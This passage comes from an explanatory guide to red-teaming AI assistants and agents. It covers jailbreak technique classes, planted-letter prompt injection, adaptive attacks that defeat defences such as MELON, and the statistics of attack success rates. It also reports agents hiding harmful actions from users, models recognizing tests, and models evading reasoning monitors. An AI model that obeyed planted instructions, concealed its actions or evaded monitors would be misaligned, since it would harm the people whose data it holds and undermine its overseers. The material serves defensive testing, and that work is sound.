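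The other case involved a product that used generative AI to process videos and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made video that caused the server to send requests into the company's internal network, which outsiders could not normally reach, and perhaps gain further privileges there. The developers fixed this flaw, known as server-side request forgery, by updating FFmpeg and cutting off network access for the component that ran it. The flaw had nothing to do with the model, so a team that only wrote prompts would not have found it.

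### Testing by hand

Human testers usually make the first attacks because they can notice an odd response and follow it up. In the claims system, a sensible first goal is something harmless, such as making the assistant put a particular word into a summary. If a planted letter can do that, the team knows the letter influences the model and can move on to attempting the forbidden email. Testers change one feature of the letter at a time and record every attempt, including failures, so they can tell which change made the difference.

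The techniques fall into a few broad classes, which teams often combine:

- The tester poses as someone with authority, so that text from a user or a document looks like an instruction from the developers.
- The tester presents a forbidden request as fiction, as role play or as routine office work. Ren and colleagues' interviewees also described stripping away the context that makes a request look harmful.
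- The tester disguises the wording through encoding, lookalike characters or another language. Srivastava and colleagues warn that developers build most guardrails around English, so an agency that receives letters in Spanish should test in Spanish.
- The tester spreads the request over a conversation. In a technique that NeuralTrust calls Echo Chamber, the attacker gets the model to refer back to its own earlier answers until its safeguards wear down.
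- The tester plants material where the system will find it later, such as in a letter, a shared folder or an agent's memory.
- The tester splits a request between text and an image so that neither looks harmful alone.

Manual testing is slow, and its quality depends on who does it. Breaking into the surrounding software requires different skills and test environments than writing prompts does (CSET, 2024). The claims agency therefore needs at least one person who can attack servers and accounts, and preferably someone who knows which sentences would look normal in a benefits letter.

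### The loop of attacker, target and judge

Microsoft's red team found that testing entirely by hand had become impractical as the company released more AI products and as these began to handle images, sound and tools. It built PyRIT, an open-source framework in the Python programming language, to automate part of the work. Many automated methods, including some that PyRIT supports, use the arrangement that Srivastava and colleagues describe, with three components:

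1. A person gives the attacker model a goal, such as making the claims assistant reveal another claimant's address.
2. The attacker model writes a prompt or a letter.
3. The target, which should be the complete assistant, processes it and responds.
4. A judge model compares the response with the goal and decides whether the attack succeeded.
5. In adaptive versions, the attacker model receives the response and the verdict and writes a new attempt. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

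An attacker model may refuse to write attacks. Srivastava and colleagues report that older models often make better attackers because their guardrails are weaker, though not always. But an older model may be worse at planning an attack over many turns, which could make the target look safer than it is. Attacker models also commonly write attacks unrelated to the target system's work. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, where only prompts about banking and finance reveal much. A few successful attacks written by human testers can give the attacker model a better starting point.

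The test setup can also distort the results. If the test copy lacks the live system's filters, attacks will succeed more often than they would against the live system. If the host slows down or blocks large numbers of requests, the testing program may wrongly record the blocked attempts as successful defences. The team also has to decide whether to start each attack in a new conversation, because a model that has just refused five versions of a request may treat the sixth differently. Srivastava and colleagues review studies in which attacks that adapt within one conversation reveal weaknesses that single prompts miss.

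Judging requires a more capable model because it depends on understanding context and intent. Even so, the judge can misclassify a polite refusal that contains the secret as safe, or a confident fabrication as a leak. Changes in an answer's style can also alter its verdict, so people have to check a sample of verdicts and measure the error rate. Where possible, the team should check the outcome directly instead of using a judge. For example, a program can search the test mail server for an invented account number to find out whether bank details left the claims system.

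Views differ on how much of an exercise to automate. Srivastava and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automated tools and keeping human experts for complex or new attacks. However, Ren and colleagues found that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on those available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One exception was a tester who used ChatGPT to rewrite false news items into many versions. The tester's team then began to lead its exercises against the defenders.

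Some of this gap comes from the evidence. Srivastava and colleagues drew on 4,340 records from academic databases, and their search was broad enough to include work on recognizing handwritten digits. Their review is a useful overview of methods but weaker evidence of how well they work in an office. The interviewees spoke in or before 2025, many of them about judging offensive content, and models have improved greatly since. Automation should work better for the claims assistant, because most of the outcomes that matter there are actions a program can detect. However, CSET notes that frameworks of this kind handle only certain types of input.

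### Why testers must follow an agent's whole chain of actions

A chatbot's reply is most of what it does, so a judge who reads the reply sees most of the result. An agent may take a dozen steps before it replies. Suppose the claims assistant can keep notes and work through a series of tasks, and a log contains these steps:

| Step | Judged alone | Judged as part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves a letter in order to summarize a claim | Normal | The letter contains planted text |
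| It saves a note on how to handle similar claims | Helpful | The planted text now outlasts the conversation |
| A week later, another caseworker asks about a different claim, and the assistant reads the note | Normal | The attacker now influences a claim whose file contains nothing suspicious |
| It looks up that claimant's bank details | Within its permissions | The caseworker did not ask for them |
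| It puts the details in a letter to an address from the note | A routine draft | The details are about to leave the agency |
| It reports that the letter is ready | Polite and accurate | The reply does not mention the bank details or the address |

A judge who read only the last line of a transcript could record a successful attack as a safe response. Conversely, an agent may report that it has sent an email when the mail software refused the request, and a judge who relied on that report would count a failed attack as a success.

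For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues call for evaluating an agent's full trajectory. They list dangers that a single reply may not reveal, including hijacked tools, altered goals and instructions that lie dormant in memory until a later session. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) tests PyRIT against such threats and against attacks that pass from one agent to another. It identifies automated testing and multi-turn adversarial conversations as the tool's strengths. But a long conversation is only one part of a chain, and the team also needs to see what happened to the records and the email.

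When testers follow a chain of actions, they have to clear the assistant's memory between attempts, or a note left by the third attempt may be what makes the fourth succeed. To find out whether a compromise persists, they also need separate trials in which they leave the memory alone, end the session and return as a different user. Nobody can try every chain, since an agent that makes just ten choices between two options can already take 1,024 paths. Testers can save effort by starting from the actions that would do the most harm and working backwards to find what text could lead to them.

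### Scoring the outcomes and assessing the damage

The team should define success before the first attack, in terms that two people would apply in the same way. For example, the organizers of a contest at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference defined a flaw as any behaviour that significantly violated the model's published description, and they required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce it. Judges still worked all weekend to review every report by hand, according to CSET. For the claims assistant, the written standard could be the list of permitted actions from the threat model.

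The red team then calculates an attack success rate for each class of attack. If 12 of 400 planted letters cause the forbidden email, the rate is 3 percent for that kind of letter under those conditions. The draft manual that NeuralTrust describes also includes pass@k, which here means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This measure matters because an attacker who can send many letters needs only one to succeed. Estimating it properly requires repeated attempts.

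An attack's success rate does not measure its damage. A malicious letter that works 3 percent of the time and exposes bank details is far more serious than one that works half the time but only makes a summary less polite. To estimate the damage, the team checks what the assistant's account could have reached when the attack succeeded. The test may have leaked only one invented claimant's details, but if the account can read 200,000 claims, the report should also include that number and whether one attack could have taken them all. The team also records whether anyone could reverse the effect and whether an alarm went off.

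### Handing over the findings

The people who receive the findings need more than a description of each attack, so in the draft manual the team also supplies a detection rule for each confirmed attack and adds the attack to the automatic tests that run whenever developers change the system. For the planted letter, the rule might raise an alert when the assistant requests bank details that the caseworker did not ask for. This would also catch differently worded letters, which a search for the original paragraph would miss.

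When nobody can patch a weakness, Sinha and colleagues suggest that the team treat it as a class and list each working attack as a separate vulnerability within that class, much as the software industry distinguishes a general type of flaw from its occurrence in one product. The agency could then close the finding about the outside email address and leave the class open. Sinha and colleagues add that such weaknesses may need longer periods before public disclosure because more organizations have to coordinate their response.

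The timing of a red-team exercise strongly affects whether anyone acts on its findings. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before release, when a serious finding threatens the launch date. In one exercise, testers broke into the backend of a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors that fed the AI. They also made the system produce false disaster reports. Managers at first considered using the reports for publicity, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. According to one of the testers, the flaw was in the system's architecture and the defenders could not fix it.

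Other organizations test just enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the "second least" compliant company in AI safety, so that regulators would focus on somebody else. Red teams also tend to have little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. By contrast, a company that tested a psychological therapy system arranged for human counsellors to follow up when its test users showed signs of distress.

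These accounts can't show how common such behaviour is. Ren and colleagues found participants through social media and personal referrals, more than half had under a year's experience, and several were university researchers. All the participants worked in China, and the study covered only people whose testing concerned harm to users. Managers might also have described the same events differently. Late testing and pressure to protect a launch date are familiar from ordinary software projects, though, so an agency elsewhere has good reason to expect them.

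Like Majumdar and colleagues, Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, partly because testers then seem less like troublemakers. The claims agency can also name an owner for each kind of finding before the exercise begins. If the team shows that letters can make the assistant send emails, the finding should go to someone authorized to revoke its permission to send them. The developers who maintain the system prompt can only reword it, which may not stop the next letter from triggering an email.

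## What a red-team result does and does not show

If one planted letter in 300 makes the claims assistant email bank details to a stranger, the red team has proved that the assistant has a weakness. If all 300 letters fail, the team has proved much less, because the next letter might work, or one of the same letters might work tomorrow. The model has no readable rule that explains the failures, so the agency has to count them and calculate what they rule out.

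### What 300 failures rule out

Assume for now that every letter has the same chance of success, p, and that no attempt affects another. Each letter fails with probability 1 − p, so n letters all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p if it would make a run of failures like this less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out solves this equation:

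(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate, is about 3/n.

If all 300 letters fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 percent, because letters that each had a 1 percent chance of working would still all fail about one time in twenty. The true rate may be zero, but 300 failures are too few to tell zero from a rate close to 1 percent.

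| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row uses the exact equation because 3/n is slightly too high when n is small. Low rates take many attempts to establish. To show that fewer than one letter in 10,000 works, the agency would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

A success rate above zero is also uncertain. With 12 successes in 400 letters, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 5 percent.

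### How a small rate grows with repeated attempts

Under the same assumptions, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63 percent chance in 100. The agency's 300 failed attempts are therefore compatible with a weakness that someone who sent 100 letters would probably exploit.

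By the same formula, limiting attempts lowers the attacker's chance of success. If the agency noticed the attack and blocked the sender after five letters, that chance would fall from 63 percent to about 5 percent, even though the model was no better at resisting any one letter.

### Why real attempts break the assumptions

Red-team attempts are rarely independent. A team might write ten letters and make 30 copies of each with different names and dates. If the assistant ignores one copy, it will probably ignore the others, so the 300 failures may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones. The upper bound could then be closer to 26 percent than to 1 percent.

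An average can also hide one attack that always works. If 299 letters never succeed and one succeeds every time, the average success rate is a third of 1 percent. Under the formula, an attacker with ten attempts would have about a 3 percent chance of success, but an attacker who found the letter that works would need only one attempt.

The opposite error appears in tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described attacks on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across planted text containing malicious instructions. CAISI counted an attack as successful when the agent completed the malicious task.

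CAISI chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average with one attempt each. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the figure rose to 80 percent. If every attack had a 57 percent chance of working on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly have brought the figure to 100 percent. Some attacks must therefore have had little or no chance of working, while others worked often.

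The results for individual tasks were more informative than the average. Attempts to run a malicious script succeeded often, and they are dangerous because they can give an attacker a foothold for many other attacks. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it, because it would do much more harm than a stray email.

The results of a much larger experiment were similarly uneven. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

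Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with attacks succeeding in 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts. By the formula, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But participants broke this model in only 13 of 37 scenarios and never in the other 24. The 39 percent is probably too low for some of the 13 and too high for most of the 24, and an agency cannot tell from the average which group its system resembles.

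The results also depended on who the attackers were. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in a family that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In these attacks, the participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation and showed it a fake control panel. If this person had not entered, the organizers would probably have measured lower attack success rates for several models, even though the models would have been the same. If a claims agency hires two testers for a fortnight, its results will depend even more on who they are.

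### Attackers who adapt

The formulas also assume that the attacker keeps sending the same kind of letter, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after each failure. CAISI measured the difference this makes using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks far better than its predecessor. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded only 11 percent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81 percent of the time.

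The team developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and measured them on another, so the 81 percent does not come from fitting the attacks to the tasks used to test them. The same attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems, which they were not designed for. The model they targeted is now two years old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but the jump from 11 to 81 percent is still a strong reason to be wary of tests that use only published attacks.

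In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Several developers had tested against a fixed list of known attacks, and others had used automated attacks without adjusting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence and got success rates above 90 percent against most of them.

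The attacks came from four methods. One computes changes to a prompt from the model's internal numbers. Another trains an attacker model by rewarding it when an attack gets closer to its goal. The third is a search program that keeps the most promising attacks and uses a language model to vary them. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives results for five defences against prompt injection.

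| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers show the model which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for planted instructions | 71% |
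| MELON | The software runs the agent twice and compares its tool requests | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against the fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching kept the attack success rate as low as 1 percent, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2 percent.

An attacker can adapt to a defense such as MELON, which runs the agent twice. On the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarize the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool request both times, planted text probably caused it. The search program evaded this check by adding a line to the planted text that told anyone merely summarizing the document to ignore the instructions above. The malicious request then appeared only in the first run, so MELON did not detect it.

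These rates do not predict how often attacks on the claims assistant would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in the tests of filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who posts letters has neither. The study was meant to find out whether anyone could break the defences, not how much work it would take. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the 12 rates are not comparable with one another, because they tested each defence on the tasks its developers had used.

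Human attackers, however, had less information and still succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the search program succeeded in 69 percent. The human figure combines the results of hundreds of people, so a typical tester would not necessarily beat the program. Even so, an agency should be slow to accept a clean result from automated testing alone. Programs have improved since October 2025, and the gap may have narrowed or reversed.

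Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they stop careless attackers, but they object to treating a good test result as proof that a defence is sound. A good result shows only that the test failed to break the defence, and theorists have proved that no complete defence exists for some kinds of guardrail. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend telling human testers how the defences work and letting them try as hard as they can to break them.

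A red-team result also depends on where the attacks came from. After the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran saved attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A tester who collects attacks from an easily fooled model and tries them on a robust one could therefore report a success rate of zero without having seriously tested the robust model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions partly because models increasingly resist the fixed attacks in older tests.

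### What each rate counts

CAISI's 81 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the competition's 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 measure different things, so they don't show that the newer model is 160 times safer, though it probably is more robust.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. A program checked the action, and a judge model checked the reply. About 16 percent of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, but only about half of those also passed the check on the reply, so the published attack success rate was 8.5 percent. Concealment matters if a user might notice an attack and stop it. In the claims system, an honest reply would not recover bank details that had already left the agency, so the agency would care more about the 16 percent.

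The choice of denominator can change a rate even more. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2 percent. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8 percent. Both rates are valid, but the lower one includes people's early experiments, while the higher one leaves out attempts that participants had judged hopeless.

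| Test | What counts as a success | What the successes are divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, known and new attacks | The agent completes the malicious task | Scenarios, with one attempt at each | 11% known, 81% new |
| CAISI, repeated attacks | The agent completes the malicious task within 25 attempts | Attacks | 80% |
| Nasr and colleagues, tests on AgentDojo | An attack revised to beat the defence makes the agent complete the malicious task | Scenarios | 96% against MetaSecAlign |
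| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | The agent takes the harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceals it | All attempts, including unsubmitted ones | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Dziemian and colleagues, reruns | A saved attack that once broke some model works on the model under test | Up to 2,679 saved attacks | 2.5% to 53%, depending on the model |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate in the last two rows. Its rate was five times higher in the reruns because every saved attack had already worked on at least one model.

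Competition participants could also see the whole conversation they were inserting text into, and they knew exactly which tool request they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But some real attackers can continue an attack over several turns, which the participants could not do. Successes were also still accumulating at a roughly steady pace when the competition closed, so participants were not running out of ideas.

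### Prompt-injection results in the 2026 system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and an agency choosing a model will probably look there first. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest (best) result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Such results help an agency choose between models, but they do not replace a test of its own assistant.

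System cards also group their tests differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several turns, and prompt injection. In a later card, for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts prompt injection under "agentic safety", alongside tests of whether the model refuses to help with malicious coding or influence operations. The user is the attacker in those refusal tests but is usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection, so a model's good record of refusing malicious users is little evidence that it will resist instructions planted in a letter.

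Few developers show how the attack success rate rises when an attacker keeps trying. The technology news site VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one had published success rates for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200. It also reported an outside test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3 percent at baseline to 78.5 percent when the attacker could continue over several turns. An agency that looked only at the baseline rate would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

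A newer model is not always harder to attack. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI acknowledges that resistance to jailbreaks got worse in both models and that the company then changed how the models handle high-risk requests. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the change only partly solved the problem.

Gray Swan has kept changing its tests. It held five more rounds of the competition between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty for prompt injections against production agents. The bounty is closer to what the claims agency needs than a test of a model in a simulated office.

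### When the judge is wrong

All of these rates depend on a person or program deciding which attempts succeeded. Srivastava and colleagues treat this as a classification problem. A judge can correctly recognize a successful attack or a harmless response, but can also miss a successful attack or mistake a harmless response for one.

Suppose the claims agency's red team sends 1,000 letters, and ten of them make the assistant disclose bank details. A judge model catches 90 percent of the disclosures and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless responses.

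| | Judge reports a disclosure | Judge reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details disclosed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing disclosed | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

The judge classifies 979 of 1,000 responses correctly, but the measured attack success rate is 2.9 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. Of the 29 reported disclosures, 20 never happened. Harmless responses are so much more common than disclosures that misjudging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than there are real disclosures. The distortion grows as the assistant gets better at resisting attacks, because real disclosures become rarer.

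The team can correct the rate if people check a sample of responses by hand and estimate the judge's errors:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate is (0.029 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1 percent. The correction works only if the sample resembles the rest of the test, and it becomes unreliable when the false-alarm rate is nearly as large as the reported rate.

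Missed attacks distort the result more when the judge reports no successes. If the judge detects only half of the disclosures, the upper bound on the disclosure rate for n responses doubles from 3/n to 6/n, so 300 responses with no detected disclosures would rule out only rates above 2 percent.

An automated attacker that is rewarded whenever the judge reports a success may also learn to fool the judge instead of harming the target. Nasr and colleagues call automated judges unreliable for this reason, and checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the Gray Swan competition, the judge model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10, and a reply had to score above 7 on every criterion to count as a success. The organizers chose that threshold from experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold could have changed the published rates.

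Searching the test mail server directly avoids most of these problems, but it cannot show whether a summary left out an important medical report. For that kind of attack, the agency needs a caseworker to read the summaries and should expect caseworkers to disagree sometimes.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, a safety lab, had found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations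 of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The 41.1 percent is the share of samples in which the model showed signs of recognizing a test. It doesn't measure how far the test results were off, because the model might have behaved the same way in many of those samples even if it hadn't recognized the test. It also excludes cases in which the model recognized the test and gave no sign. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so this kind of monitoring is becoming a less dependable check.

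The effect on prompt-injection tests is less certain, because most of this evidence comes from alignment tests. A model that identifies a likely test might treat a planted letter with more caution, which would make the assistant look safer than it is. It might also conclude that nothing real is at stake and follow the letter's instructions, which would make the assistant look less safe than it is.

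The agency can look for the effect in its own exercise. The red team could send the same letters through two test copies, one with realistic invented records and one that is easy to recognize as a test because every claimant is called "Test Person" and has the same birthday. If the success rates differ by more than chance would explain, the model is probably responding to the artificial details. Similar rates would be reassuring, but the model might have recognized both copies as tests.

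### The charge of "security theater"

Because red-team results can mislead in so many ways, some critics doubt that red-teaming deserves its place in policy. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk of generative AI verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They object that developers and regulators rely on the term despite the lack of consensus on what it means, though they don't call red-teaming useless.

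Their six case studies give the charge some support. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led its organizers to cancel a release. Developers often didn't say how they had dealt with the problems, so outsiders could not tell whether the repairs worked. They published examples of what the testers had found in only three of the six cases. Some testers with little time kept eliciting the same easy kind of harmful answer instead of looking for others.

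Of 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone agrees on, such as leaks of private data. Most of that research was therefore not relevant to an agency worried about bank details.

None of the exercises stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence against red-teaming than it first appears. Developers may have repaired the worst problems beforehand, and a test can be worthwhile without blocking a product. The case studies also cover early models. In every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which suggests it was not an empty ritual. A better criticism is that the organizers had often not said in advance what result would stop a release.

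As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover the exact version under test, the threat model, the acceptable level of risk, the testers' resources and whether somebody else could reproduce the work. For the claims assistant, the organizers might specify that the attacker is a stranger who can send 50 letters, and that an attack succeeds if any bank details reach an outside address. The agency might also decide beforehand to remove the assistant's permission to send email after one successful attack. Without that decision, a manager who sees three disclosures in 300 attempts could call the result a 99 percent pass.

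Reproducibility is harder to combine with realism. Another team can repeat a test exactly only if the attacks stay the same, but real attackers change theirs. CAISI's design is a good compromise because its red teamers could adapt their attacks on one set of tasks, then measured the finished attacks on held-out tasks. Another team could repeat that measurement or start again with new attacks.

Even a red-team test that is repeated faithfully will not reproduce every success. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate is specific to the session in which it was measured, and suggest averaging several runs. In the Gray Swan reruns, many attacks failed against the same model they had previously broken. A second team should therefore compare success rates and not expect every attack to work again.

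Outsiders also need access to the attacks, which developers have good reason to keep from criminals. Gray Swan published its test environment and 95 attacks that had not worked on any closed model. It gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models, and the full set to the British and American government institutes. The claims agency could do the same on a smaller scale by keeping its successful letters confidential and letting an independent assessor rerun them.

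## Using control assessment and red-teaming together

A control assessor checks whether each of an assistant's required safeguards is in place and working. A red team examining the same assistant starts from a harmful outcome, such as a stranger receiving someone's bank details, and looks for a way to reach it despite the safeguards. The red team can find attacks that the assessor may overlook because no required safeguard addresses them, but it learns only about the paths it tries.

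### What each kind of test misses

Assessors judge most controls one at a time, but controls that work separately can interfere with each other. NIST gives the example of encrypting traffic inside a network, which can stop monitoring software from reading it. An assessor could mark both controls "satisfied" because the encryption works and the monitoring software runs, even though the organization can no longer see an attack in progress.

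An assessor also has trouble with harm that leaves every protected component intact. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that sorts security alerts for an organization's defenders. An attacker plants text in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst looks at it. The controls that protect passwords and servers can all pass assessment, because the attacker has not stolen a password or touched a server.

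A red team does not test most of the controls on the list. It has little reason to check whether backups can be restored, whether someone closes the accounts of departing employees, or how long the agency keeps its logs. Its coverage also depends on its members. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating an exercise does not necessarily widen its coverage if the organization assembles the team the same way each time.

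### How the results feed each other

The red team can use the assessor's documents to decide where to look. The security plan lists the assistant's accounts, connections and tools, and it records where the owner has departed from the baseline. Each open weakness in the plan of action is a possible step in an attack. Testers can also look for controls that passed on little evidence, such as a filter that the assessor checked only through an interview.

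In return, the red team's findings show which controls to add or tighten. NIST says organizations can use red-team results to assess how effective their controls are. To do this, the team has to go through each successful attack step by step and identify which control should have stopped it. That control may be missing or set too loosely.

Failed attacks deserve the same attention. The team should separate attempts that a database permission stopped from those the model happened to ignore, because only the permission is a rule the assessor can confirm. A report that counts both as "blocked" makes the system look better protected than it is.

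Exchanging results once is rarely enough, because a repair can create a new weakness. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends "break-fix cycles", in which an organization alternately attacks and repairs the system until it resists a wide range of attacks. The paper adds that purple teaming, which combines attack and defence continually, may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of red-teaming would.

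### An invented example: the permit office's email assistant

The agency and test results in this example are invented. A public agency that issues building permits gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming email, searches internal documents and can send email. The documents include complaints from neighbours, whose names the agency has promised to keep secret.

A control assessor checks three safeguards that matter here:

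- **Access.** The assistant can open only the documents that the employee using it may open. The assessor signs in as a junior clerk, asks for a personnel file and gets a refusal.
- **Logging.** Every search and every email appears in the log, with the time and the employee's name.
- **Encryption.** The agency encrypts its stored documents and its connections to other mail servers.

All three controls pass, and the assessor is right about each of them.

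A red team then acts as outsiders who can email the agency but have no login. It sends 200 emails containing planted instructions to a test copy of the system, and testers playing employees ask the assistant to deal with the inbox. In six of the 200 attempts, the assistant emails internal data to an outside address. The success rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 6 percent. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Given the uncertainty in the rate, this chance could be anywhere from about 40 to 95 percent.

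None of the three controls failed during these attacks. The employee had permission to read the documents, the log recorded all six emails, and the data travelled to the attacker over an encrypted connection.

The agency could reword the system prompt, but it would have to test again to learn whether the rate had fallen, and no number of tests could show that it had reached zero. Instead, the agency adds a rule to its mail software that lets the assistant send mail only to approved addresses, which belong to staff and two partner agencies. The list leaves out applicants because anyone, including an attacker, can apply. When a member of the public needs a reply, the assistant drafts it and an employee sends it.

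The red team rewrites its emails to account for the new rule and makes another 200 attempts. The model still sometimes follows planted text, and the log records its requests to send email to outside addresses. The mail software blocks every such request, so none of the 200 attempts gets data out by email.

The second result would be weak evidence by itself. Two hundred failures rule out only success rates above about 1.5 percent, and at that rate an attacker with 50 attempts would still have a slightly better than even chance. But the rule is ordinary software, so a control assessor can verify it directly. The assessor reads the code, then uses the assistant's account to request an email to a forbidden address, without involving the model at all. A few more checks cover the ways in which such rules usually go wrong:

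- Does the rule also apply to the copy and blind-copy fields?
- Does it compare the whole address, or would it accept an outside address that contains the name of a partner agency?
- Who can edit the approved list, and does the assistant have a tool that could add an address to it?
- Can the assistant's account reach the mail server without passing through the check?

The red team showed why the agency needed the rule, and the assessor can show that it holds for addresses and wordings that nobody tried.

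### The routes that the rule leaves open

The rule controls where email goes, but not what it contains or any other way out of the system.

| Route | What could happen | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| An approved mailbox | A partner agency's mailbox automatically forwards its mail to an outside account | Approve individual addresses and ask partners to turn off forwarding |
| A draft reply | The assistant puts a complainant's name in a draft, and a busy employee sends it | Mark any passage that came from an internal document |
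| Images and links | A web address in the assistant's answer carries data out when the employee's browser loads an image | Block outside images and links in answers |
| Shared folders | The assistant saves a file where outsiders can open it | Remove its permission to write to those folders |
| False information | The assistant leaves a neighbour's objection out of a summary, and no data leaves at all | Have an employee read the original before deciding on the permit |

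The agency is unlikely to think of every route. SAFE-AI warns, in its note on the disclosure of sensitive information, that the complexity of typical AI systems makes it hard to identify all vulnerable pathways. Kressel and colleagues therefore call for some continuous monitoring to address the remaining risk.

In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ordinary ChatGPT accounts an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that works in a similar way. Willison (2026) noted the change with approval. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. With it on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages and cannot use agent mode or download files for analysis.

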